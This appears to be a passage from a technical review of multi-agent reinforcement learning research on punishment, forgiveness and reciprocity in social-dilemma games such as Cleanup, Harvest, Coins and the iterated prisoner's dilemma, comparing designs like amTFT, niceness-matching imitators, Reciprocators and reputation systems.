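uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/4) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/4) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward and the sums run over the other four agents. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually lose weight. The term with α works like envy, because it lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead. The term with β works like guilt, because it lowers the reward when the agent itself is ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

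Guilt worked best in Cleanup. When all five agents had this motive, two of them learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent in a group of five could keep the harvest sustainable by fining the others.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Harvest, agents only have to hold back, and a fine can discourage overharvesting at the right time and place. In Cleanup, a fine for staying in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive. In both games, the benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the envy or guilt signal. In Harvest, the group ate many more apples but lost much of the gain to fines.

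The formula also shows how long an envious agent has a reason to punish. Suppose its running total is 2, one co-player's is 6, and the other three have 1 each. Envy subtracts (5/4) × 4 = 5 points from its reward per step. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 point, but the leader's total falls to −44 and the envy disappears.

The fine then gradually counts for less in the running total. If totals keep 97% of their value at each step and both agents keep earning as before, the leader is ahead again after about 80 steps. Until then, the envious agent has no reason to fine it again.

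Envy therefore produces punishment that ends once the offender has fallen behind, whether or not the offender complies. A richer agent remains a target even after it starts harvesting responsibly.

Hughes and colleagues did not measure which agents received the fines. In their theoretical argument, they assume that defectors are the main targets, because an agent that tries to avoid fines may end up cooperating and because agents that police others may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but the published measures are group totals and cannot confirm either.

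### When good behaviour does not stop the punishment

If agents punish whoever is richer, some targets may be unable to escape punishment by cooperating. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. To earn the same as an agent in the poorer half, one in the richer half would have to limit itself to a third as many apples.

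One of the motives Demir and colleagues tested penalises an agent when its recent reward differs from the average of the others. Under this motive, the richer and poorer halves of the agents fired about equally often, but the richer agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the poorer agents deliberately targeted the richer ones, because removing them narrowed the gap in rewards. Under the envy and guilt motives, the poorer agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving.

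In a later version, agents compared themselves using each agent's recent reward relative to the lowest and highest values that agent had reached, and they could share this information only when they could see each other. The two halves then spent similar amounts of time out of the game.

The original result is the best evidence from these games that agents may keep punishing others regardless of how the targets behave, but it is indirect. Beams may have hit the richer agents more often simply because those agents spent more time near the apples. The figures are also averages for each half of the group, so they do not show whether agents hit the same target repeatedly.

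Altruistic motives, by contrast, can remove the reason to punish. Wei and colleagues gave each agent in a pair a motive that put 30% of the weight on its own return and 70% on its partner's, with an added preference for equality. Fining the partner takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the partner, so, leaving equality aside, it would lower the agent's weighted return by 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 50 = 35.3 points.

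In the harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning attempts failed half the time, both altruistic agents cleaned the river in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten for agents with envy and guilt. Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that their altruistic agents tend not to punish free-riders. The agents' success does not show whether they would respond if a partner stopped cleaning.

### Learning whom to punish from the group

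The agents in the studies above punish because of differences in reward. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces agents that learn what to punish by observing what the rest of the group punishes.

In a modified version of Harvest, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the orchard it occupies. The group does best by planting a single colour, but half the agents prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green. In a modified version of Cleanup, there are two types of pollution, and apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one of them. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and can turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider.

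A first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. A second hit while the mark is visible removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit.

Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view. The training data cover every occasion when any agent was close enough to hit another, including those when it chose not to fire. An agent receives a bonus for hitting a target that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for hitting anyone else.

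Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to fill more than half of the orchard on average, and returns rose in both games even though punishment itself reduced rewards. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in the pollution game, so the agents did better because they used the beam differently. Some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

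They also estimated how likely an agent was to be hit while it was each colour. The classifier widened the gap between free-riders' risk of being hit and that of agents planting the dominant colour. This gives agents a clear incentive to change their behaviour, and one that does can quickly lose the colour that made it a target. The classifier takes only one image as input, so it has no record of what the agent did before.

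This resembles forgiving punishment, but the resemblance depends on what the designers let agents see. If agents kept the colour of their worst offence for the whole episode, the same learning rule could produce punishment that lasted as long. The policy network has a memory, so an agent could track an offender after its colour changed. Vinitsky and colleagues report hits by colour and not by individual, so it is unclear whether any agent did this.

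The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise returns rose early in training and then fell. One explanation they suggest is that once punishment has eliminated an offence, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval, so the offence can return. Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma have a similar problem, because they get little practice at responding to defection when it is rare.

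*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that rules with no direct benefit help agents learn stable enforcement. This may be because an arbitrary rule creates more offences, which gives agents more chances to learn how to punish and how to avoid punishment. That practice would make enforcement more reliable, but it would not determine how long agents keep punishing a rule-breaker.

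Designs also differ in whether the wronged agent does the punishing (direct punishment) or another agent does (third-party punishment). *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compares the two in populations of deep Q-learning agents. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation by the end of training than direct punishment did. Using both led to the most cooperation and took the fewest episodes, but direct punishment produced the highest total reward. These results describe whole populations, so they don't show whether individual agents stop punishing once an offender complies.

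Sanctions can work even when agents have no memory of their partners. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien let players in a prisoner's dilemma choose a move and, at the same time, name a move by the other player to penalise. If the other player made that move, it lost some reward to the punisher.

In one game where players can penalise defection, mutual cooperation earns 1 point and defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5. If the cooperator penalises defection, a penalty of 2 reduces the defector's payoff to −0.5. The penalty arrives in the same round as the defection, so it deters even a player who does not care about the future. Pairs of Q-learning agents consistently cooperated after about 500 steps, although they could not observe earlier moves. An increase in cooperation after researchers introduce sanctions is therefore not evidence that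 agents track offenders.

### Reputation and gossip

Agents can also receive a record of how others have behaved. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) studied this by training 120 agents to play Cleanup in groups of five. Each agent had a motive to avoid cleaning less than the group average and a much weaker motive to avoid cleaning more.

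Agents in the identifiable condition received the cleaning record of every group member, while those in the anonymous condition received information only about members within nine squares. Identifiable groups earned an average of 604 points per episode and cleaned for 422 steps, compared with 339 points and 299 steps for anonymous groups. Identifiable groups also took turns at the river more often. When 120 people played a slightly different version of the game, identifiable groups earned 1,227 points and anonymous groups earned 982.

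Each agent's record keeps 97% of its value from one step to the next, so an act of cleaning loses half its weight after 23 steps and about 95% after 100. A lapse therefore affects an agent's standing only briefly. The agents could fine each other with a beam, but McKee and colleagues compare groups by their contributions and returns, not by who fined whom. The improvement may not have depended on fines, because the added motive makes low contributions unpleasant even if nobody responds to them.

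Reputations can last much longer in Wu and Silva's version of Harvest. Each of the ten agents rates every other agent between −1 and 1. An agent lowers its rating of another when it sees that agent eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. It also lowers its rating of every agent in view when there are no apples around. It raises its rating of another agent only when that agent stands next to one of the last two apples and doesn't eat it.

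An agent sees another agent in yellow if its opinion of that agent is zero or higher, and in red if it is negative. Depending on the condition, agents keep their opinions to themselves, share them with agents within five squares, or share them with everyone. At every step, an agent's reward also includes its reputation.

With any of these reputation systems, agents collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without one. The proportion of hits that landed on agents with a negative reputation was highest when agents shared their opinions with everyone, but rewards were less equal in that condition. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation may have suffered repeated time-outs from the whole population, which would have made it harder to restore its reputation.

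That would be the closest thing in these games to grim punishment by a group, but Wu and Silva offer it only as a possible explanation. The share of hits on agents with bad reputations would be the same whether ten offenders received one hit each or one offender received ten. That share also depends on how many agents have a bad reputation at the time.

The rules of the reputation system make recovery difficult. An opinion stays the same until there is new evidence, and responsible harvesting in a full orchard does not count as evidence. Suppose an observer's opinion of an agent is −1, and each new observation has a weight of 10%. If other observers have no influence, the agent must be seen leaving one of the last two apples alone seven times before the opinion rises above zero. It cannot do this while it is in time-out. Agents may therefore keep punishing a reformed offender because its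 reputation does not yet reflect its behaviour.

The beam may also have contributed only a little to the improvement. Reputation can add or subtract up to 1 point per step, so a perfect reputation is worth as much as eating an apple at every step. Agents with reputations spent less time in time-out than selfish agents, while collecting more than twice as many apples.

### Measuring repeated punishment of one agent

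None of the studies in the table below reports how often agents hit the same target again after it had started to comply.

| Study | What agents can observe about others | What the results show about targets |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Current position only; all others look alike | Nothing |
| Hughes and colleagues | Each agent's recent reward | Nothing; the theory assumes defectors are the main targets |
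| Wei and colleagues | A single co-player, with memory of past events | Agents learn not to fine each other |
| Demir and colleagues | Recent rewards | Richer agents spend more time out of the game under one motive |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Colour of latest work and a temporary mark | Risk of a hit for each colour |
| McKee and colleagues | Each agent's recent cleaning | Nothing |
| Wu and Silva | Good or bad reputation | Share of hits on agents with a bad reputation |

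A forced-deviation test could fill this gap. Researchers would switch learning off, make one agent strip a patch of apples, and then have it harvest responsibly for the rest of the episode. They would record every hit it received and compare the hits with those from a second run where it never stripped the patch. The other agents would be forgiving if the extra hits stopped soon after the agent began harvesting responsibly, and grim if they continued until the end of the episode.

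The comparison would have to account for other reasons agents fire. Stripping a patch makes apples scarcer, and selfish agents fire more when apples are scarce, regardless of who took them. The offender may also be richer after its deviation, which would lead envious agents to fire at it. Researchers could control for both by removing the same apples in the second run and giving the agent the same reward, without letting the others see it take them.

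For grim reciprocity to have a fair chance of developing, each agent would also need a recognisable appearance that did not change with its behaviour, and a network with enough memory to connect another agent's appearance with an offence hundreds of steps earlier. Researchers should also record whether the other agents stop cleaning or start overharvesting after an offence, because agents can punish by withdrawing cooperation without using the beam.

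## Agents built to reciprocate in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Agents trained selfishly in gridworlds rarely learn to punish by withdrawing cooperation, so several research teams built this kind of reciprocity into their agents. The designer decides what counts as an offence, how large an offence triggers a response, and what ends the response. The forgiveness is therefore designed rather than learned, so these experiments can test how selfish learners react to a forgiving partner but not whether agents would learn to forgive on their own.

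### Punishing until the partner's gain is gone

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts tit-for-tat to games in which cooperation takes many steps. Its agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), uses a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, both learned through self-play before the game starts. Agents learn the cooperative policy by training on the sum of both players' rewards and the defecting policy by training on their own rewards. During the game, amTFT starts by cooperating and then follows four steps.

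1. It compares each of the partner's moves with the move that the cooperative policy would have made, and estimates how much the partner gained by the difference.
2. It adds this gain to a running total, the partner's debit.
3. When the debit passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough to make the partner lose what it gained. The designer can also make the loss larger than the gain.
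4. It then returns to the cooperative policy.

The threshold makes the agent lenient, because small or doubtful offences go unpunished. The limit on the punishment makes it forgiving.

With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and γ = 0.95, amTFT would defect for two rounds, because the partner loses slightly less in one round of mutual defection than it gained by defecting. In the version of Coins that Eccles and colleagues used, about 50 coins appear over 500 steps, so two cooperating players each earn about 1 point every 20 steps, while two defecting players earn nothing on average. Taking one wrong coin gains 1 point, so amTFT would have to defect for about 20 steps to cancel the gain. Literal tit-for-tat, with one step of punishment for each step of defection, would therefore be too weak to deter players from taking wrong coins.

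Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a selfish learner with amTFT as its partner, and it learned to cooperate. Selfish agents trained through ordinary self-play had failed to do so.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

To use amTFT, an agent has to see its partner's moves and predict their consequences. The same two researchers designed a simpler rule that needs neither. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, had the agent track its own average reward since the start of the game. It cooperates while that average is above

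T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

and defects otherwise. Here ρ_CC is the average reward it would get if both players cooperated, ρ_CD is what it would get by cooperating with a defector, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its leniency.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a single defection by its partner lowers the agent's average only to 2.97, so the agent keeps cooperating. The partner would have to defect 12 times in a row before the agent stopped cooperating. After 1,000 rounds of cooperation, it would take 112 defections, because the many earlier rounds of cooperation keep the average high.

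Once the average has fallen below the threshold, the partner can raise it by cooperating while the agent defects. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize." In the example with 12 defections, the agent earns 5 points a round during the apology and resumes cooperation after two rounds. But if both players first defect for 50 rounds, the apology takes another 39 rounds. If two such agents are both below their thresholds, they defect forever, because each earns only 1 point a round.

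Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a partner who always cooperates eventually earns the full reward for mutual cooperation, while one who keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run rewards do not depend on the starting state. This assumption fails in Harvest, where the agent's rewards may stay low after a partner strips a patch, even if the partner then starts cooperating.

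In Fishery, the main test, two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if an agent lets it swim across, it matures and is worth 3 points to the other agent. Agents using the reward rule kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

They also compared the rule with amTFT in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the two do best together if neither scores. In a risky variant, the other player loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2.

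| Game | Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Pong | Own-reward rule | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Risky Pong | Own-reward rule | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule of waiting for losses before responding does at least as well as amTFT. In the risky variant, an agent using that rule detects a defector too late, so its partner scores more by defecting. amTFT still rewards cooperation in this variant because it judges each move by its expected effect.

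The amTFT agents score below 0 when they play copies of themselves, whereas two perfect cooperators would score 0. The negative scores suggest that the copies sometimes mistook each other's play for defection. They could return to cooperating after such a mistake because their punishments end, whereas grim agents with the same detector would have defected for the rest of the game.

### Matching a partner's niceness

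Both of these agents switch between two fixed policies. Eccles and colleagues instead built agents that adjust how well they behave to how well their co-player behaves. A selfish agent, the innovator, learns alongside one or more imitators. Each imitator earns the ordinary rewards of the game plus an extra reward

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

which is highest when both have been equally nice. An agent's niceness at step t is a discounted sum over its past actions,

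N = Σ λ^(t−i) nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the niceness of its action at step i. Eccles and colleagues write γ for λ, the share of each action's weight that remains after one more step. They note that a larger value makes the imitator slower to forget, and that the choice balances provocation against forgiveness.

Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins, which counts as −1, and then behaves perfectly. The table shows how much of that −1 remains.

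| Steps since the offence | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The imitator can retaliate by taking one of the innovator's coins, which also counts as −1. This brings the two sums closer together only while more than half of the original offence remains. Ignoring the reward for collecting the coin, the imitator therefore has a reason to retaliate for 13 steps at λ = 0.95 and for 68 steps at λ = 0.99.

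At λ = 0.95, an imitator may let a single theft pass if no suitable coin is nearby. If the innovator steals every 20 steps, however, the remaining offence never falls below 0.56, so the imitator always has a reason to retaliate and can punish the thefts steadily.

In Cleanup, niceness counts acts of cleaning, so there are no negative acts to remember. When an innovator stops cleaning, it loses 5% of its credit each step at λ = 0.95, and the imitators' incentive to clean falls too. When the innovator starts again, its credit begins to rise immediately. Memory therefore delays the imitators' response when the innovator stops, but also slows the return to full cooperation.

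Eccles and colleagues used λ = 0.95 in every experiment, so their results do not show whether an imitator with a longer or shorter memory would have taught innovators better.

### What the innovators learned

The researchers tested two ways of scoring an action. One used a formula written by hand for each game. The formula counted stolen coins in Coins, units of waste removed in Cleanup, and, in Harvest, how many other apples grew near each apple an agent took. The other used a "niceness network", which learned to estimate how much an innovator's action raised or lowered the imitator's future reward.

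In Coins, both kinds of imitator led to higher total rewards than two selfish agents did, and players took a larger share of their own coins. The niceness network learned sensible scores, which averaged −0.35 over 100 episodes for taking the other player's coin and close to zero for everything else.

In Cleanup, one innovator learned alongside four imitators. These groups cleaned far more and earned much higher returns than selfish groups. In one representative episode, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined in. The network did almost as well as the handwritten formula, even though it had to learn which actions helped others.

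In Harvest, reciprocating groups first declined as selfish groups did, then recovered as imitators began to match how sustainably the innovator harvested. The recovery came sooner and went further with the handwritten formula. Selfish agents picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas harvesting evenly would put the average at the halfway point.

Eccles and colleagues trained a separate network to predict every agent's next action in Cleanup and measured how strongly its predictions linked one agent to another, to check that imitators were responding to the innovator. With the handwritten formula, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction and 0.28 between imitators. With the niceness network, the corresponding values were 0.35, 0.21 and 0.22. Influence between selfish agents was 0.27.

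The evidence of reciprocity is much stronger for the handwritten formula than for the learned one, whose highest value is only slightly above the selfish baseline. A high value also does not show how imitators react to a lapse. A forced-deviation test would have to stop the innovator from cleaning for a while and record when the imitators stopped and resumed.

Other experiments separate the effect of reciprocity from that of copying. The imitators that used the niceness network also had an incentive to choose the same actions as the innovator. In Cleanup, groups whose imitators had only this copying incentive did no better than selfish groups. Matching niceness still worked without the copying incentive, but less reliably across training runs.

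When copies of a trained innovator continued to learn without imitators, they soon returned to free-riding, as the first section described. They had cleaned because imitators made cleaning worthwhile, not because they had become generous. This is good evidence that forgiving reciprocity can teach selfish learners to cooperate, but they keep cooperating only while the reciprocators remain.

### Settling an account

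An offence against an imitator fades with time. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators that keep an account instead. A Reciprocator estimates how much each of its partner's actions changed its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. It adds this to the balance and subtracts the effect of its own action on the partner:

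new balance = old balance + (partner's effect on me) − (my effect on partner).

At each step, the agent also receives an extra reward equal to the old balance multiplied by its own effect on the partner. If the agent loses 2 points to a partner's unexpected theft, the balance falls to −2. An action that makes the partner lose 2 points then earns an extra reward of (−2) × (−2) = 4 and brings the balance back to zero. Further retaliation earns nothing extra. A favour worth 2 points from the partner would also have brought the balance back to zero, but waiting would not, because the balance does not decay over time.

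Zhou and colleagues subtract the agent's own effect because punishment or reward could otherwise continue without end. The subtraction should also prevent the echo of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. If both agents make the same estimates of the effects, the thief's balance is +2 after the theft and zero after the retaliation, so it has no incentive to retaliate in turn.

In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2, two selfish learners averaged −1.98. When a selfish learner played with a Reciprocator, the selfish learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. In Coins, a selfish learner learned to take more of its own coins when paired with a Reciprocator, and two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps.

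In prisoner's dilemma experiments where the agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell during training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the agent measures influence. Once the learner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer counts as a favour, and the Reciprocator begins to exploit the learner. The learner then defects more often, the reciprocal reward takes effect again, and cooperation returns. By the same logic, the Reciprocator would eventually stop counting defection against a partner who always defects.

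Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the reciprocal reward by hand, to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins. They point out that Coins requires little memory, since the current positions of players and coins often show what a player has just done. Success in Coins is therefore weak evidence that an agent can connect a punishment with a much earlier offence.

### A running statistic that resets

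Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, returned to switching between two policies, but their agent can learn both while it plays. It never observes its partner's rewards, so it estimates them from what its own Q-function would predict if the players swapped roles. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own value plus a multiple of this estimate, while the defecting policy subtracts a multiple of it instead.

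A statistic G decides which policy the agent uses. While the agent is cooperating, it updates

G ← max(0, G + δ),

where δ is the value it would expect if its partner followed the cooperative policy, minus the value given the partner's actual move. If G exceeds a threshold, the agent defects for K steps, resets G to zero and ignores δ until the K steps are over. It then cooperates again.

G can therefore come back down in two ways. Below the threshold, it falls whenever the partner does better than expected. Suppose the cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time, and the partner's cooperation is worth d more to the agent than its defection. A defection then raises G by 0.95d and each cooperative move lowers it by 0.05d, so it takes 19 cooperative moves to offset one defection. At 99%, it would take 99. If the policy always cooperated, a cooperative partner could never do better than expected,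 so G would not fall.

Once the threshold is crossed, the agent punishes its partner for K steps, whether the partner cooperates or keeps defecting, and then abruptly returns to cooperation with a clean record. The floor at zero stops a partner from saving up credit for later defections, which the rule based on average reward allows.

Morri and colleagues paired the agent with one trained by PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two PPO agents ended in mutual defection. An agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 points while its PPO partner earned 3.7. When the agent could switch between policies, the pair earned a combined 5.99 of a possible 6 points, even when the agent was still learning both policies. By the end of training, the switching agent cooperated almost all the time, so the PPO agent had learned to avoid punishment.

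The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 grid where agents can also zap each other. The table gives the average and reported spread over five runs.

| PPO agent's partner | Dirt cleaned by the PPO agent | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another PPO agent | 160 ± 40 | 14 ± 5 |
| Cooperative policy only | 160 ± 90 | 18 ± 5 |
| Switching between policies | 189 ± 22 | 16 ± 2 |

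A partner that switched to defection may have taught the PPO agent to clean more, but the average combined reward was highest when the partner always cooperated. The switching partner attempted about twice as many zaps as the purely cooperative one, and a zapped player cannot clean. The ranges overlap across the five runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that punishment is less useful where players mainly need to divide up the work.

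### Clear responses or graded ones

Eccles and colleagues found that their imitators did not match the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT in Coins. They think this is because a learner can easily connect amTFT's switch from full cooperation to full defection with its own actions, while an imitator that becomes slightly less nice gives a weaker signal.

Their comparison cannot isolate this cause, because amTFT also had the advantage of policies learned beforehand with access to both players' rewards. They also did not compare results numerically, because they had rebuilt Coins for their own study. The later results with PPO partly support their explanation, since sharp switching taught partners well in the prisoner's dilemma even without such policies.

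Eccles and colleagues see three obstacles to using amTFT in larger games. It needs an accurate model of the world to judge the partner's moves. It also needs one well-defined way of cooperating, but in Cleanup a group can do equally well with different agents cleaning the river. Finally, it can only choose between two policies, even though a partner may be cooperating partially. An imitator learns what to match as it plays and can match any level of cooperation.

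Some designs are intermediate. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets an agent choose a separate degree of cooperation, between 0 and 1, towards each other player. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) scales punishment to the severity of the defection. Eccles and colleagues suggest combining a learned measure of niceness with sharp switches between policies.

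### How a designer could make these agents grim

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a suite of test environments, makes memory length an explicit setting. Its agents remember a fixed number of their partners' recent actions, increase sanctions while defection continues and reduce them when cooperation resumes. A defection can affect an agent's response until it is no longer among the remembered actions, whereas for an imitator its influence shrinks at every step.

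In the other designs, what ends a punishment is not always memory, so lengthening the memory would not always make the agent grim.

| Agent | What ends the punishment | What would make the agent grim |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT | The partner has lost what it gained | Requiring a loss too large to inflict before the game ends |
| Own-reward rule | The agent's average reward is back above the threshold | A threshold for resuming cooperation that it can never reach |
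| Imitator | The offence has faded, or the imitator has matched it | Removing the fading is not enough, because matching still settles the score |
| Reciprocator | Equal retaliation, or an equal favour | Not counting its own retaliation or the partner's favours |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | K steps have passed | A value of K longer than the game |

In Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, a forgiving agent differs from a grim one by a single number. Morri and colleagues set K and the threshold by hand but don't report their values. They propose that future agents learn when to switch policies and for how long, so training rather than the designer would determine the length of punishment.

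## Training with varied, chosen and learning partners

An agent can learn how long to punish only from partners with whom the length of punishment matters. Selfish agents that train only with each other seldom become such partners, because they soon all defect and have no cooperation left to restore. Some researchers have therefore changed the partners instead of building reciprocity into the agents. They have varied the partners' motives or strategies, let agents choose whom to play, or trained agents to influence partners that are still learning.

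### When a grudge costs more than it saves

The payoffs only partly support the conjecture that a grim agent does badly with partners who explore or change their policy, because it treats every lapse as a betrayal, and that a forgiving agent does badly with partners who exploit others. The table gives an agent's long-run average points per round after a partner's first defection, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each column describes what the partner does from then on.

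| Agent's strategy | Always defects | Plays tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | Defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (x = 1/3) | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 2.17 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A grim agent does badly with a tit-for-tat partner, which defects in response to its punishment, but earns 5 points a round from a partner that keeps cooperating regardless. Occasional lapses by a partner therefore do not train an agent to forgive unless the partner also stops cooperating when the agent does.

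Among exploiters, only those who keep switching between cooperation and defection give grim trigger an advantage over tit-for-tat. Permanent defectors do not, because a tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation only after its partner has. They penalise players who return to cooperation before their partner does, as generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do.

A late defection is also weak evidence of betrayal. Suppose a partner that has cooperated for many rounds has a 2.5% chance per round of defecting by accident and a 0.5% chance of switching to permanent defection because of something it has learned. If it defects, the odds are five to one that the defection was an accident. If the agent cooperates once more and the partner defects again, the odds are about eight to one that the partner's policy has changed. The agent loses 1 point by waiting a round if the partner really has switched.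 If it permanently stops cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, it loses 2 points in almost every later round.

### Partners with unknown motives

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) varied how much each agent's reward depended on other agents' rewards. At the start of each episode, the training program divided the agents into random groups. Each agent then received a randomly weighted average of its group's rewards.

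In a two-player game, the agents share rewards in half of the episodes and are purely selfish in the other half. Baker used payoffs of 4 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, an agent that puts more than a third of the weight on its partner's reward does better by cooperating, even with a defector. An agent's random weights pass this threshold in three out of eight episodes, so agents meet partners with very different incentives.

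Each agent sees only a noisy reading of the weights and is told how noisy it is. The noise level varies between agents, so one may know that the two share rewards while the other can hardly tell. The poorly informed agent can learn from its partner's behaviour. If the partner cooperates, the two probably share rewards, so the agent should benefit from cooperating in return.

This probably gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate too, since a partner who is unsure of the relationship will respond to cooperation. Baker cites a similar 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, rational players would normally defect throughout, but they often cooperate if they think the other player might be using tit-for-tat or might prefer cooperation.

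After training, Baker removed the sharing and the noise and tested the agents in the ordinary game. The results depended on what the agents had known about their relationship during training.

| Training condition | Behaviour in the ordinary game |
|---|---|
| Selfish rewards only | Unconditional defection |
| Shared rewards, with separate noise levels and readings | Cooperation with each other and retaliation against defectors |
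| Shared rewards, with equal noise levels but separate readings | Cooperation, but often with unconditional defectors too |
| Shared rewards, with equal noise levels and identical readings | Unconditional defection |

Noise alone was not enough to produce reciprocity. Reciprocity never appeared when both agents had the same information, because neither could learn anything from watching the other.

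Baker also gave each agent a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself during training, which made reciprocity much more stable. Earlier versions may defect where current agents no longer do, so the current agents would keep practicing how to respond to defection.

The test for reciprocity compared how often an agent defected over ten rounds against two scripted partners, one that always defected and one that always cooperated. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both defect nine times against the defector and never against the cooperator. Against the defector, generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/3 would average six defections, and win-stay, lose-shift would defect five times. The test can therefore detect reciprocity, and perhaps generosity, but it cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger.

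In a version with three agents, two play in each round while the third watches. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a scripted cooperator or defector it had only watched. The agent defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this.

A harder test checked whether an agent would still favour a cooperative partner after that partner had played against an unconditional defector, and so might well have defected with good reason. Agents learned to do this only if their training had included both uncertainty and a large share of earlier versions, and even then they were far from consistent.

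Random sharing also raised the group's total reward in Cleanup and Harvest, but uncertainty made no difference in those games. Baker did not test those agents against defectors, so they may simply have become more generous.

### Strategies trained against more than 170 opponents

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) drew opponents from a library of more than 170 strategies, many from earlier research, rather than varying motives. They call their training reinforcement learning, but the algorithm works on whole strategies rather than single rewards. It plays candidate strategies against the library, keeps or moves towards those with the highest scores, and tries new variants. Matches use the standard payoffs and last 200 rounds in the main tournaments.

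When Harper and colleagues restricted the candidates to deterministic memory-one strategies, training produced grim trigger. When they also allowed probabilistic ones, training produced a strategy that cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.52 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.12 after DD.

This strategy looks lenient, because it overlooks about half of its partner's defections. But once it has defected against a cooperating partner, it always defects again. Its response to one accidental defection therefore depends heavily on the partner:

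- With a copy of itself, mutual cooperation takes about 101 rounds to return. The player that slipped keeps defecting until the other stops cooperating, and then the two have only a 1.5% chance per round of both cooperating at once.
- With a tit-for-tat partner that slips, cooperation returns after about ten rounds.
- With a partner that slips once and then always cooperates, there is a 48% chance that the strategy retaliates. If it does, it exploits the partner for the rest of the match.

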